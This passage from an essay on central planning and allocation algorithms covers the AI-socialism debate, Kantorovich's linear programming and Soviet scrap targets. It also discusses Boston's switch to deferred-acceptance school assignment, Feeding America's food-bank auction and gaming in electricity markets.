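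The economist Craig Pirrong replied to Sandbu in *No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem*, on the blog Streetwise Professor. Some of the reply is abuse, but it contains a good argument. Sandbu's system would learn about preferences and costs from vast numbers of transactions. Once AI decides who gets what, those transactions stop, so the system gets no new data from them.

Daron Acemoglu took a position between these two in 2023, though closer to Pirrong's. Writing for Project Syndicate, he called "AI socialism" an interesting thought experiment but a superficial answer to Hayek, who was concerned with how people create information as well as how they use it. He added that information isn't the only thing that matters. In his view, the Ukrainian famine of the early 1930s happened because Stalin had enough information and used it to take as much grain as possible, not because he miscalculated.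 A planner with better data might have taken more.

Acemoglu also thinks AI may undermine the markets that Hayek defended, because a few large companies now collect so much of the information. He would regulate these companies to keep decisions decentralised, though few of Hayek's admirers would welcome that.

There is little left to dispute about whether computers can handle the volume of calculation in a central plan. The Soviet economist Nikolai Fedorenko once joked that a fully balanced plan for the following year would be ready in 30,000 years, with the help of computers. Machines have improved enormously since then, but AI has helped most with the volume of calculation, which critics of central planning consider the least important obstacle. Lynne Kiesling, in Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation*, distinguishes computation, which machines do well, from economic calculation,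 which means judging what people give up when they use a resource one way instead of another. The Cosmos Institute likewise says that processing power was never the main obstacle.

### What recording can capture

AI has also made it much easier to gather data, including data about things people cannot explain. A lot of knowledge that nobody can put into words leaves traces that a machine can learn from. Polanyi may have been right that no amount of theory could replace a driver's skill, but developers of self-driving cars could train the software on recordings of what happened on the road, without needing drivers to explain what they did.

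The Cosmos Institute accepts the example but thinks driving is unusually easy because it is mostly seeing and reacting. It describes a bank manager who meets a local business owner to discuss extending a loan and senses that something is wrong. The manager interprets the owner's tone using knowledge of earlier meetings and of how business is done in the town, and risks their reputation on the judgement. The essay argues that no increase in processing power will close the gap between an AI and such a manager.

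That is too confident. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite systems that already match or exceed people in some tests of language and vision, and the distinction between reacting and interpreting has been a poor predictor of what machines can learn. The lack of outcomes is a more lasting difficulty, because the bank finds out whether it was right only about the loans it makes. New York's bail records had the same gap.

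The essay's better argument is that every dataset reflects an earlier judgement about what was worth recording, and a model trained on it reproduces that judgement along with the facts. For example, the records include the transcript of the meeting, the accounts and whether the owner repaid, because someone decided to keep them, but they omit the handshake and the length of the pauses.

An optimiser can inherit gaps in an institution's records, and these are harder to notice than a bad objective or a bad training target. An agency that records both spending and illness can switch its measure of need from one to the other, but it cannot account for whether patients have a lift to the clinic if its forms have never recorded that. An audit of the model's errors may not reveal the omission, because the auditors work from the same forms.

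People are selective too. A nurse in a clinic sees only the patients who come, and a bank manager may mistake an unfamiliar accent for dishonesty. Recording whole conversations instead of filling in a form leaves fewer decisions about what to record to the form's designer, though someone still chooses which rooms have microphones. Records and staff should be compared by what each misses, and the two together will usually miss less than either alone.

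### What nobody knows yet

The claim that some data do not exist until people act has held up best, although the critics' examples vary in quality. The Cosmos Institute borrows one from the economist Israel Kirzner, in which a mother pays a salesman five dollars for a toy that calms her teething child, then sees that it is a clear plastic container of marbles. She had marbles at home and could have made the toy for less than a dollar. She knew all the facts but had not thought of acting on them, and the Institute doubts that anyone could program the alertness she lacked. But finding an overlooked use for known items is a search problem, and computers are good at those once someone has told them to look for a way to calm the child.

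The essay's other example is stronger. Sony co-founder Akio Morita launched the Walkman in 1979, although the company's own surveys had found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. Better analysis of the surveys would not have helped, because people came to want the product partly by seeing and using it. But the decision was hardly decentralised, since Morita overruled the rest of the company. The new information came from customers, who were free not to buy the Walkman.

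A central planner could run trials like that. Both Mises and Lange assumed that people under socialism would choose their own consumer goods, so a planner could put a new product on sale and see how it sold. Software can also choose which trials to run, much as the exploring model in the hiring study picked applicants partly to learn about them. Pirrong's point about vanishing transactions therefore applies fully only to a system that also decides what people consume.

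When a single planning authority turns an idea down, nobody else has the machines to try it, so the authority never learns if it was wrong. If Sony had turned the Walkman down, another company could have tried something similar with its own money. The same problem applies to the steel and labour in Mises's railway. When several people who disagree about how to use them can all bid, their bids show what the steel and labour are worth.

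Pirrong's own field offers a partial solution. The organisations that run many American electricity grids collect offers from power stations and bids from buyers, sometimes for every five minutes of the day, and a program works out which stations should run. Pirrong compares this to the scheme that Lange and another socialist economist, Abba Lerner, proposed. The computation is central, but the operator doesn't need to know why a station has become more expensive to run. The people who do know include the extra cost in their offer, provided they have a reason to be honest.

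For most proposed systems, then, much depends on the agency's share of its market. A health service that buys one wheelchair in twenty can check its optimiser's valuations against what other buyers pay. If it buys nearly all of them, there is no outside price to check against, and a manufacturer with a new design has only one customer to convince. The service could preserve some of that information by letting patients or local clinics spend part of the budget as they choose, including on wheelchairs the optimiser would reject.

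## Computing the plan: linear programming in Soviet industry

Some planning problems involve little hidden knowledge. A factory's managers may know exactly how fast each machine works and what they have to make, and need only work out which machine should do what. In 1938 engineers from the Soviet Plywood Trust took such a problem to Leonid Kantorovich, a 26-year-old mathematician in Leningrad. His solution began linear programming, which many optimisers still use, and later earned him a share of the Nobel prize in economics. Soviet industry tried to use the method while keeping most of its old targets and prices, so its experience is a useful test of what an optimiser can change by itself.

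### Eight machines and five kinds of wood

The Trust had eight peeling machines and wanted five wood products in fixed proportions. Every machine could make every product, but some machines were relatively better at one product than another. The engineers wanted to make as many complete sets of the five products as possible.

This is a linear programme, a problem in which the objective and all the constraints are sums of variables, each multiplied by a fixed number. If a machine spends twice as long on a product, it makes twice as much. Uchoa and Sadykov (2024), in *Kantorovich and Zalgaller (1951)*, count 36 variables and 12 constraints in the plywood problem. Two of the machines were identical, which leaves seven types. The time each type spends on each of the five products gives 35 variables, and the number of sets is the last. Seven constraints keep the machines busy all day, and five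 keep the products in proportion.

There is always a best plan in which at most 12 of the 36 variables are above zero. But there are about 1.25 billion ways to pick 12 variables out of 36, and each gives a system of equations to solve. Kantorovich avoided solving them all by giving each product a provisional price and adjusting the prices until the plan balanced.

In *L. V. Kantorovich*, Gardner (1990) shows how this works with two machines and two kinds of wood. In a day, the first machine can peel 10 units of either kind. The second can peel 20 units of wood A or 40 of wood B. The factory needs equal amounts of both.

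Suppose the starting prices are 5 for A and 3 for B. The first machine then earns most by peeling A, and the second by peeling B, so the factory gets 10 units of A and 40 of B. Since A is short, its price goes up. At a price of 6, the second machine earns 120 a day from either wood, so it can split its time equally between them, and the factory gets 20 units of each.

We can also use the prices to prove that this plan is the best. Only their ratio matters, so let A be worth 2 and B worth 1. The first machine can then produce wood worth at most 20 a day, and the second at most 40, for a total of 60. A set with one unit of each wood is worth 3, so the two machines can make at most 20 sets a day.

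These are shadow prices. An extra unit of A would let the factory make two-thirds of a set more, while an extra unit of B would add only one-third. Prices alone don't tell the second machine's operator how to divide the day between the two woods, because the machine's output is worth the same with either.

Wrong prices do much more harm. If the two woods had the same official price and managers were rewarded for the value of their output, the second machine would peel only B, and the factory would make at most 10 sets a day. Gardner considers Kantorovich's main economic insight to be that an optimal plan always has its own prices, and that managers who maximise value at other prices will not achieve it.

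In *Mathematical Methods of Organizing and Planning Production*, a translation of the 1939 booklet that presented the method, Kantorovich (1960) took the proportions as given. He wrote that a Soviet enterprise's basic task was "the fulfillment and overfulfillment of its plan". The planners therefore set the method's objective, and he presented that as an advantage.

It is not clear how much the Plywood Trust gained. NeMoskva (2026), a Russian news site, reports a 5% rise in productivity. But a Russian history of the subject, *Создание линейного программирования* ("The creation of linear programming"), found nothing in the literature about what became of the calculations. One of Kantorovich's colleagues recalled only that the customer was quite satisfied.

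### Cutting bars

The booklet also has a chapter on reducing scrap. In one example, a plant has to cut 100 pieces of each of three lengths, 2.9, 2.1 and 1.5, from bars 7.4 long. The obvious method, cutting one piece of each length from every bar, takes 100 bars and leaves 0.9 units of scrap per bar, or 90 units in all. Kantorovich's solution takes 90 bars.

| Pieces cut from each bar | Bars cut this way | Total scrap |
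|---|---|---|
| One 2.9 and three 1.5s | 30 | 0 |
| Two 2.9s and one 1.5 | 10 | 1 |
| One 2.9 and two 2.1s | 50 | 15 |
| All bars | 90 | 16 |

Shadow prices again show that no plan can do better. Suppose pieces of the three lengths are worth 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 of a bar. At these prices, the pieces cut from one bar are never worth more than one bar in total. The 300 pieces are worth 90 bars, so the plant needs at least 90 bars.

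Suppose the plant also has to deliver 80 units of scrap to a steelworks, a target planners set when the plant was producing 90. With the new cutting plan, it has only 16 and misses the target. If managers lose a bonus for this, they have a good reason to go back to wasting metal.

Adding the scrap target to the program as a constraint would not help. The 300 pieces contain 650 units of metal, so a plant that must also deliver 80 units of scrap needs at least 730 units, or 99 bars. The best available plan under the optimiser's own objective would then use nine extra bars to meet the target.

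The program would, however, show that each extra unit of required scrap uses 1/7.4, or about 0.14, of a new bar, if we ignore the need for whole bars. Anyone who looked at that figure could see that the plant was using good metal to meet its scrap target. The planners would still decide whether to drop the target.

The steelworks may really need the scrap, though. Under the better cutting plan, the plant returns 74 fewer units of scrap but also uses 74 fewer units of new metal. If planners cut the steelworks' output target to match, the steelworks can manage with less scrap. If they keep the target, or give the saved metal to another factory, the steelworks has to find more iron elsewhere.

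### The story of the Egorov works

People often tell the story of the scrap problem as a true one about the Egorov railway-car works in Leningrad, but accounts of it differ. Kantorovich's younger colleague Viktor Zalgaller did introduce the cutting method there in 1948 and 1949, and the two men published a book about the work in 1951.

Vershik (2007), in *L. V. Kantorovich and linear programming*, recalls that proposals for better cutting clashed with bonuses for people who collected more waste. Vershik, who studied under Kantorovich, doesn't name a plant or year. The Russian history, citing a 1973 work, reports that the first trials left plants short of their scrap delivery targets, which affected several steelworks. It doesn't name the plants either.

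Two other accounts supply the more dramatic details. Gardner retells a version by the economist Aron Katsenelinboigen, in which the Egorov works halved its scrap, leaving steel plants in the region short. The party then summoned Kantorovich for allegedly sabotaging the economy, and the military rescued him because it needed him for its atomic programme. In NeMoskva's version, a railway-car plant used 4% more of its metal in 1949 and nearly lost its bonus because it missed its scrap target. The authorities then demanded another 4% the next year, an example of the ratchet effect. NeMoskva quotes Kantorovich as saying that this would have meant using 101% of the metal, and that he had to write a paper explaining why that was impossible.

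The figures in these two versions fit together surprisingly well. If another 4 percentage points would have brought the plant to 101%, it was already using 97% of its metal, up from 93% before the improvement. Scrap would then have fallen by slightly more than half, from 7% of the metal to 3%. Gardner also writes of "tremendous quantities" of scrap, which is an exaggeration if the figure was 7%. According to the 1951 book, as quoted in the Russian history, the typical saving for bars and similar materials was 2 to 5%, so a gain of 4% is believable.

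A clash between better cutting and scrap targets therefore probably happened somewhere. But none of these accounts cites a record from the plant or the party, and the Egorov version can't be traced to a document of the time. The preface to the 1951 book, which Uchoa and Sadykov translate in full, includes thanks to the Egorov staff but no mention of a penalty. This omission is weak evidence against the story, since writers in Stalin's Soviet Union had good reason not to complain in print about the plan.

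### Why Gosplan said no

Kantorovich wanted to apply the method to the whole Soviet economy. In 1942, after leaving besieged Leningrad, he finished a long manuscript on how to do it, and a friend in the Academy of Sciences sent it to Gosplan, the state planning agency. Boldyrev and Düppe describe its reception in *Programming the USSR*. Kantorovich later recalled that at a meeting in 1943 the statistician Boris Yastremskii pointed out that "the fascist Pareto", an Italian economist, also talked about optimums. In 1944 Vladimir Starovsky, who ran the central statistical agency, told Kantorovich that he considered it impossible for Gosplan to put the proposals to any practical use.

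According to Uchoa and Sadykov, officials privately discussed whether to arrest Kantorovich. He gave up economics for several years and was depressed for some time.

The archives opened so far don't fully explain the decision. Uchoa and Sadykov mention the practical objection that solving such large problems would take a vast number of human calculators, but think the main objections were ideological. In Marxist theory, the labour needed to make a good determines its value. In the plywood example, wood A is worth twice as much as wood B because of what the two machines can do, regardless of labour. Kantorovich's models also sometimes treated labour as one scarce input among others, along with energy and raw materials.

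He tried to make the idea safer by renaming shadow prices "objectively determined valuations". Vershik thinks this was a clever choice because Marxists had no defence against the word "objectively".

Gosplan's reasoning is clearer from 1954, when a vice rector of Leningrad University wrote to the Soviet premier in support of the method. Gosplan economists replied that it conflicted with the labour theory of value and would need too much information and computation. They would accept it for transport and for cutting materials, as long as local and industrial authorities used it rather than national planners.

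The officials had some good arguments. The vice rector had promised in the letter that optimisation would raise national output by at least 50 to 70%, far more than the cutting work could justify. And in 1943 no computer could have done the calculations.

But their compromise also protected Gosplan's own decisions. A factory could save metal with a better cutting plan without anyone reconsidering the price of metal, whereas a national plan with its own shadow prices would have shown which official prices were wrong, and by how much. Gardner reports that Kantorovich had already written to Gosplan to suggest reforming the prices it used in planning, and that Gosplan had replied that no reform was necessary. It is hard to tell how far officials were defending doctrine and how far their own authority, because both gave them a reason to allow the method only where it left prices alone.

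### Steel tubes by the ton

By the late 1960s Soviet planners were using linear programming in parts of the steel industry. *Optimizing things in the USSR* (Said, 2016), a blog post that draws on Michael Ellman's 1973 book *Planning Problems in the USSR*, describes what they were trying to improve.

Until then, planners had balanced supply and demand by hand. They often tracked only the 10,000 most important of several hundred thousand goods. When they raised one target, they usually raised the targets of its direct suppliers but not those of the suppliers' suppliers.

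Suppose every ton of steel takes 0.3 tons of coal, and every ton of coal takes 0.2 tons of steel for mining equipment. A planner who wants 100 more tons of steel orders 30 more tons of coal and stops there. But mining that coal uses 6 tons of steel, which takes another 1.8 tons of coal, and so on. The economy must produce about 106.4 more tons of steel and 31.9 more tons of coal, so the plan contains a shortage from the start. A computer could easily correct this kind of error.

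Planners also grouped thousands of types of steel tube into a few classes and measured them by weight. Factories could easily raise their tonnage by making thick tubes, so they made too many of them, and thin tubes were always scarce.

The scheduling problem in steel involved about 60,000 customers, 10,000 products and 500 producers. Some producers were better at certain products, as in the plywood factory, and a linear programme could assign orders accordingly. It could also plan for thin tubes separately, avoiding the total tonnage that the hand-made plans had depended on as a proxy.

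A better schedule doesn't automatically change what a factory manager wants to do. If a mill can make 100 tons of thick tubes or 60 tons of thin ones in a day, and the manager's bonus still depends on tonnage, following an order for thin tubes cuts the output that counts toward the bonus by 40%. The authorities could enforce the schedule, but they would have to keep checking that managers weren't finding excuses to make thick tubes.

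Said describes the gains from linear programming in some industries as modest, without giving a figure. He offers three reasons for this. Politics kept some cement factories open although the optimal plan would have closed them. The optimisers could work only on narrow parts of the economy, so they couldn't adjust the plans of upstream suppliers. And their objectives used values that administrators had set without any clear principle. Said thinks this last problem may have been the most important. The plywood example suggests why, since a program that maximises output at the wrong prices can choose the wrong products.

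### Planning on two levels

A central optimiser doesn't have to hold every detail. In 1960 the American mathematicians George Dantzig and Philip Wolfe showed how to split up a large linear programme. As Uchoa and Sadykov explain, the centre sets prices for shared resources and revises them in response to each unit's production offers, much as Lange's planning board would.

In Hungary, János Kornai, who later described the soft budget constraint, and the mathematician Tamás Lipták designed a scheme in which the messages went the other way. The centre gives each sector a quantity of each shared resource. Each sector works out its own best plan and reports its shadow prices, and the centre moves resources to the sectors where they are worth more.

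For example, the centre might give engineering and textiles 50 units of electricity each. Engineering reports that one more unit would add 5 to the value of its output, while textiles reports 2. The centre then moves electricity from textiles to engineering, which makes an extra unit less valuable to engineering and more valuable to textiles. If both values change by 0.1 per unit moved, they become equal at 3.5, when engineering has 65 units and textiles has 35.

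This reduces the data the centre needs, but it gives each sector a reason to misreport, as Soviet targets did. If textiles adds 1 to every value it reports, it gets 40 units of electricity instead of 35.

### How much computing power mattered

The early cutting work needed no computer. A plant may have too many possible cutting patterns to list, so Kantorovich and Zalgaller started with a few and used shadow prices to look for a better one. If a new pattern yielded pieces worth more than one bar at the current prices, they added it and recalculated. When no such pattern existed, the plan was optimal.

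They searched using two sheets of paper, one semi-transparent. Each sheet had a graph of the best value that could be cut from a given length, and sliding one over the other showed where combining pieces gave a higher value. In one worked example from the 1951 book, this reduced the metal needed for each finished article from 1.61 bars to 1.5. American researchers published the same general technique, now called column generation, about a decade later.

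Gardner wrote in 1990 that computers still couldn't store and process the data for a detailed plan of the whole economy, which would need hundreds of thousands of shadow prices. Opponents had called the hope of computing such a plan in Moscow "computomania". Computers today can easily store a few hundred thousand prices, and commercial software routinely solves linear programmes with millions of variables.

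However, the difficulty of computing a plan grows much faster than its size, as the statistician Cosma Shalizi argued against computerised planning in 2012. With standard general methods, the time needed can grow roughly as the number of variables to the power 3.5, so a problem a thousand times larger can take about 30 billion times as long. If a computer solved a problem with 12 million variables in one second, it would then need about a thousand years for one with 12 billion. A really detailed national plan could easily get that large, because it would have to treat the same product at different places and dates as separate variables.

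Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell, who defend computerised planning, point out that most products use only a small number of others directly, so nearly all the entries in a national table of inputs are zero. Planners can also work through rounds of suppliers, as in the steel and coal example, and stop when the remaining corrections are tiny. With 10 million products, 100 direct inputs for each and 20 rounds, this takes about 20 billion multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in well under a minute.

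That reply is strong if the aim is a plan that balances, but weaker if the aim is the best plan, because the calculation starts from a chosen list of final products and one fixed way of making each. Shalizi's estimate is for the harder problem of choosing among alternatives. It also assumes a general method and a sufficiently exact answer, whereas an agency can often accept a good plan that isn't optimal.

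Some choices don't fit a linear programme, however fast the computer is. Gardner notes that Kantorovich's approach assumes machine time is perfectly divisible. A planner can give half a day's machine time to wood A but can't build half a railway. Problems with many all-or-nothing choices can be much harder to solve, and there may be no prices that support the best plan.

A lack of computing power thus limited national planning in 1943 and caused many of the errors in the hand-made plans of the 1960s. It can't explain why better cutting failed to spread, because factories could calculate cutting plans by hand. The Russian history lists the lack of computers among the obstacles but ranks it below the conflict between optimal plans and the way the economy rewarded and managed people. Data were a problem too. Said mentions a Soviet researcher who complained that he spent 90% of his time cleaning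 data and only 10% on modelling.

### When the reward was part of the problem

Vershik's memoir contains a good counterexample to his own conclusion that the Soviet system was organically unable to accept innovation. In about 1959 the authorities asked Kantorovich to work out new taxi fares, and he gave the job to a team of 15 to 20 mathematicians, who had a week to do it. NeMoskva quotes Kantorovich as saying that new fares were needed because drivers refused short trips and so were often idle. He proposed a charge for starting a journey and a lower rate per kilometre.

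To use invented figures, a driver charging 12 per kilometre earns 12 for a one-kilometre trip and 120 for a ten-kilometre trip. With a starting charge of 10 plus 10 per kilometre, the driver earns 20 and 110, so short trips pay much better and long ones slightly worse. The government introduced a starting charge in 1961, and Vershik recalls that the team's predictions about demand proved accurate.

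Shadow prices also had some influence on policy. Planners had treated land, water and forests as free, and Kantorovich's calculations gave them a value. According to Gardner, Kantorovich counted the adoption of this reform among his greatest successes.

Both projects used mathematics to reduce waste, but the taxi project succeeded where the cutting work struggled, probably because the authorities had asked for a new reward. Drivers could earn more by following the new fares. A railway-car plant that followed the new cutting plan could lose its bonus, because nobody had asked Zalgaller to revise the scrap target. These are only two cases, and a taxi fare is much easier to change than a network of industrial targets, but they suggest that an optimiser will have trouble changing behaviour when its users are still paid to meet the old targets.

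An agency can look for such conflicts before it adopts a system by listing every target its staff will still have to meet, adding each one to the program as a constraint, and seeing how much worse the best plan becomes. Whoever set a target that makes the plan much worse should have to justify it, and may have a good reason, as a steelworks short of scrap would. The test will miss unwritten targets that managers enforce, so the staff who have to meet them should help make the list.

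## Writing allocation rules that reward honest behaviour

The Soviet taxi fares worked because the mathematicians were allowed to change what drivers earned. Economists who design allocation systems today often start with incentives too. They assume that people will act in their own interest, and try to write rules that make it in people's interest to give the centre accurate information. Their work is the best evidence that a central algorithm can change an institution's incentives.

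### Three pupils and three schools

Boston already had a central algorithm for assigning pupils to public schools in 2003. Families ranked up to five schools. The city gave each school a priority order, which favoured pupils with a sibling there and, for half the seats, pupils who lived within walking distance. Lottery numbers broke ties. In the first round the algorithm used only first choices, and the seats it gave out were final. It then tried to place the remaining pupils in their second choices, if those schools still had seats, and so on down the lists.

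Suppose three schools, Elm, Oak and Ash, have one seat each. Ana and Ben both want Elm most, then Oak, then Ash. Cara wants Oak, then Elm, then Ash. Ana has the highest priority at Elm, followed by Ben and then Cara. At Oak the order is Ben, Cara, Ana.

If everyone is honest, Ana gets Elm and Cara gets Oak in the first round. Ben then tries Oak, where he has the highest priority, but Cara already has the seat and he ends up at Ash. If he had ranked Oak above his true first choice, he would have got Oak.

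David Gale and Lloyd Shapley described an alternative, deferred acceptance, in 1962. Its main difference is that every seat stays provisional until the end:

1. Ana and Ben apply to Elm, which holds Ana and rejects Ben. Cara applies to Oak, which holds her.
2. Ben applies to Oak. He has a higher priority than Cara, so Oak holds him and rejects her.
3. Cara applies to Elm, where Ana has a higher priority, so Elm rejects her.
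4. Cara applies to Ash and gets the seat. Nobody has an application left to make, so all three places become final.

Ben now gets Oak with an honest list. Deferred acceptance is strategy-proof for pupils, which means that no pupil can gain by misreporting their preferences. Ben lost his priority at Oak under the old rule by trying Elm first, but now he keeps it, so a rejection from Elm doesn't hurt his chances at Oak. Putting Oak first can't help him get into Elm, and would lose him the Elm seat if Ana chose another school.

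A full proof also has to rule out indirect gains, in which a false list sets off a chain of rejections that eventually frees a better seat for the pupil who submitted it. Dubins and Freedman published such a proof in 1981, and Roth published another in 1982. The guarantee doesn't extend to schools that set their own priorities, but in Boston the city set the priorities.

If Ben had known to put Oak first, the old rule would have given all three pupils the same places as deferred acceptance. The new rule helps him because he no longer has to know how to plan his list. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Pathak and Sönmez, 2008) proves more generally that, under the old rule, honest families in effect lose priority to families who plan their lists.

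### Families who had not played the old system

Some Boston parents understood the old rule well. A parents' group in the west of the city advised members to choose a less popular school as a safe second choice, and the city's own guide told families to "consider choosing less popular schools". In *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism*, Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues (2006) looked for signs of this strategy in the lists families submitted for 2001–02. The Lyndon, a sought-after elementary school, had 50 places. It was the first choice of 151 pupils but the second choice of only 45. Listing it second was a wasted choice because pupils who had listed it first had already filled the school.

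Many other families wasted their second choice. Of 15,135 pupils, 2,910 put two oversubscribed schools at the top of their lists, and 782 of these got no place at any school they had listed. The researchers reran the assignment and found that 63 of the 782 would have got a listed school if they had deleted their second choice. This is a lower bound, because it counts only one kind of mistake and one way of correcting it. The mistake seems to have been more common at schools open to the whole city, perhaps because no neighbourhood group warned parents about them.

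The city usually measured success by the share of pupils who got their stated first choice. That share was about 80%, as Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues reported in *The Boston Public School Match*, but it was misleading because some pupils had named a school they thought they could get instead of the one they wanted. When the researchers ran the existing elementary school lists through deferred acceptance, the share fell from 77.9% to 73.7%. An optimiser told to maximise that share would have kept the old rule. In July 2005 the Boston School Committee voted to replace it, after the superintendent argued that the change would reduce the harm to parents who strategised badly or not at all.

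All this describes behaviour before the switch. *Allocating Students to Schools* (Che, Grenet and He, 2025) reviews what happened in cities that made a similar change. In New Haven, under the old type of rule, families with alternatives such as private school were more willing to risk applying to the most popular public schools. This difference disappeared after the city adopted deferred acceptance, which is good evidence that the old rule had caused it.

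However, fairer incentives do not guarantee fairer results. When England banned the old type of rule, poorer pupils in some areas ended up in worse schools. Richer families had been avoiding the most popular schools for fear of wasting their first choice, and the ban made it safe for them to apply.

### Parents who don't trust the rule

People often misreport their preferences even when honesty is their best strategy. Freer, Klein and Ortega (2026), in *Experimental School Choice with Parents*, ran a simulated school choice with 324 parents, in groups of 18 competing for 18 seats at seven schools. A parent who got the top school earned £55. Only 26% of the parents using deferred acceptance, a rule that makes honesty the best strategy, submitted an honest ranking. Yet 88% of all participants, including a comparison group of students, passed a quiz on how their rule worked.

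These false lists did little harm under deferred acceptance. They never improved a parent's result and rarely changed it. Under two other rules the researchers tested, misreporting hurt a larger share of the people who tried it. A city adopting deferred acceptance should therefore expect it to limit the harm families do themselves by misreporting, but shouldn't rely on the submitted lists to show what parents want.

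Limiting the length of the list can remove even this protection. If Cara could name only two schools, an honest list of Oak and Elm would leave her with no place, so she would have to drop one of them to make room for Ash. Such limits are common. Che and colleagues cite Paris, where pupils can rank eight high schools although a district typically has between 10 and 17.

Deferred acceptance can leave two pupils who would both prefer to swap places, because a swap might put one of them ahead of a third pupil with a higher priority. In the experiment, pupils under deferred acceptance got a school at position 2.84 on their true list, on average. A rule that ignored priorities and minimised the average position lowered it to 2.35, but half the pupils missed a place they wanted while someone with a lower priority got it. A Boston task force had at first recommended a strategy-proof rule that lets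 pupils trade priorities. The superintendent chose deferred acceptance partly because he thought families should not be able to trade sibling priority.

Even the order in which the algorithm fills seats can undo a policy. Boston meant to favour local children by reserving half of each school's seats for them, but its algorithm filled those seats first. The local children with the best lottery numbers took the reserved seats, and those with worse numbers then had to compete for the open seats. According to Che and colleagues, the reservation gave local children almost no advantage. Filling the open seats first would have let in more local children.

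### Bidding for food

Feeding America, a charity, passes donated food to about 210 regional food banks. *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (Prendergast, 2017) describes the central queue the charity used until 2005. The next offer, usually a truckload, went to the food bank that had received the least food relative to the number of poor people in its area. That food bank had four to six hours to accept or refuse.

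The queue met its own objective almost perfectly, since a food bank with 1% more need received 1.01% more food. But food was measured by weight, so a pound of potatoes counted the same as a pound of pasta. Feeding America also supplied only about a quarter of the food banks' stock and knew little about the rest. It once offered potatoes to the Idaho food bank, which already had a warehouse full of them.

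Under the queue, food banks had a reason to accept such offers, because they lost their turn if they refused. Feeding America had made this rule to please donors by clearing their warehouses quickly. Altmann, in *Choice by Design*, estimates that food banks were about three times as willing to accept a given load under the queue as they are now.

Since July 2005 food banks have bid for loads of food in an artificial currency called shares. Feeding America gives out shares according to need, the same standard of fairness it used to apply to pounds of food. Sealed-bid auctions take place twice a day, and each night the shares spent that day go back to all the food banks in proportion to need. Shares can't buy anything else, and a food bank that spends them on potatoes has fewer left for cereal, so it has a reason to bid only for what it can use. Bids can also be negative, which lets a food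 bank earn shares by taking a load nobody wants.

The auction is not strategy-proof, because winners pay what they bid. A food bank that would pay 1,000 shares for a load, but expects nobody else to offer more than 600, will bid just over 600. If it guesses wrong, the load may go to a food bank that values it less. Prendergast, who sat on the design committee, wanted the winner to pay only the second-highest bid, which in a single auction would remove the reason to bid low. The other members thought "you pay what you bid" was easier to understand. Food banks can see past prices and choose from dozens of loads a day, so a wrong guess probably does little damage.

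At the new prices, food banks would give up 49 pounds of fresh produce for one pound of cereal, which showed how far off the old objective had been. *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (Prendergast, 2022) estimates that the reallocation raised the value of the food by 21%, or $115 million a year, and saved another $16 million in transport. Small food banks obtained 72% more pounds per client than large ones. Altmann's model of individual bids suggests a larger gain, equivalent to 32.7% more food, with 87.9% of food banks better off. Both estimates infer the value of food from the bids, so they don't directly measure whether hungry people ate better.

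Annual donations also rose by more than 100 million pounds of food. An earlier draft, Prendergast's *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (2016), notes that the rise coincided closely with the switch, but every food bank switched at once, so there is no comparison group to confirm the cause. Part of the increase clearly comes from the new rules, which let food banks auction their own surplus for shares. They put up about 12 million pounds a year.

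John Arnold, a food bank director on the committee, told Prendergast at the start, "I am a socialist. That's why I run a food bank." He became one of the system's keenest users. The committee added several safeguards for small food banks, including credit and an appeals panel. Small food banks have used the credit a lot, but nobody had appealed by the time of Prendergast's 2017 paper.

Feeding America gained both by no longer deciding which food bank needed what and by coordinating centrally. It still sets the budgets, the supply of shares and the rules. Altmann attributes 36% of the gain to letting food banks show how much they want each load, and 48% to offering many loads at once instead of one after another, which is a form of central coordination. New York's high schools also gained from more central coordination when they replaced a system of separate, overlapping offers with deferred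 acceptance. Che and colleagues cite one study's estimate that the new system achieved about 80% of the possible improvement over neighbourhood assignment, compared with at most 35% under the old one.

### Electricity and the gain from holding back

On the American grids that collect offers from power stations, the operator's program accepts the cheapest offers first until it can meet demand. The last offer accepted sets the price for all the accepted offers.

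Suppose demand is 100 megawatts (MW) for an hour. One owner offers 60 MW at $20 per megawatt-hour, a second offers 50 MW at $50, and others offer ample power at $80. Each owner's offer price equals their true cost. The program takes all 60 MW from the first owner and 40 MW from the second, so the price is $50. But the first owner can earn more by offering only 40 MW.

| | Honest offers | First owner holds back 20 MW |
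|---|---|---|
| Power from the three sources | 60, 40 and 0 MW | 40, 50 and 10 MW |
| Price | $50 | $80 |
| First owner's profit | $1,800 | $2,400 |
| Buyers pay | $5,000 | $8,000 |
| Cost of generating the power | $3,200 | $4,100 |

In both cases, the program finds the cheapest plan based on what the owners tell it. The owner's extra $600 costs buyers $3,000, of which $900 is wasted by running more expensive stations.

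Holding back pays here because the first owner is large. If four owners each had 15 MW of the cheap capacity, one of them would have to hold back more than 10 MW to raise the price. That owner would then have less than 5 MW to sell and would earn a profit below $300 instead of $450. Competition therefore gives owners much of the incentive to be honest that strategy-proofness provides in deferred acceptance.

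The operator could make honesty profitable for large owners too, by paying each one the amount its power saves. Without the first station, the other stations would spend $6,500 to meet demand, and with it they spend $2,000, so the owner would receive $4,500 for its 60 MW. Its profit would be $3,300 if it offered everything and $2,400 if it held back 20 MW. But on the same principle the second owner would receive $3,200, and buyers would pay $7,700 in total. That is nearly as much as they pay when the first owner games the ordinary rule, though without the $900 of waste. As with the factory that knew its own costs, honest information is expensive to get.

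### JPMorgan's bids

Grid operators rely heavily on supervision instead. In July 2013 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approved a $410 million settlement with JPMorgan over its bidding in California and the Midwest between September 2010 and November 2012. FERC found 12 manipulative strategies that made grid operators pay unjustified premiums, according to the Los Angeles Times' *JPMorgan settles energy market rigging case for $410 million*. The bank admitted the bidding practices but did not admit that they broke the rule against manipulation, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *FERC Approves Enforcement Settlement Regarding California Bidding Practices* explains.

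Troutman's *JPMorgan Settles FERC Manipulation Allegations for $410 Million* (2013) lists some of the allegations, including offers below zero in the market for the next day's power, schemes to collect high payments for changing a station's output, and false information about generating units. The owner in the example keeps power off the market, whereas the below-zero offers priced it too low. A low offer might still be profitable. Suppose a station costs $50 per megawatt-hour to run when the price is $30. It should stay off, but if running entitles it to a separate payment of $40, its owner gains by offering below cost to make sure the program selects it. A program that picks the lowest offers treats this one the same as an offer from a station that is actually cheap to run.

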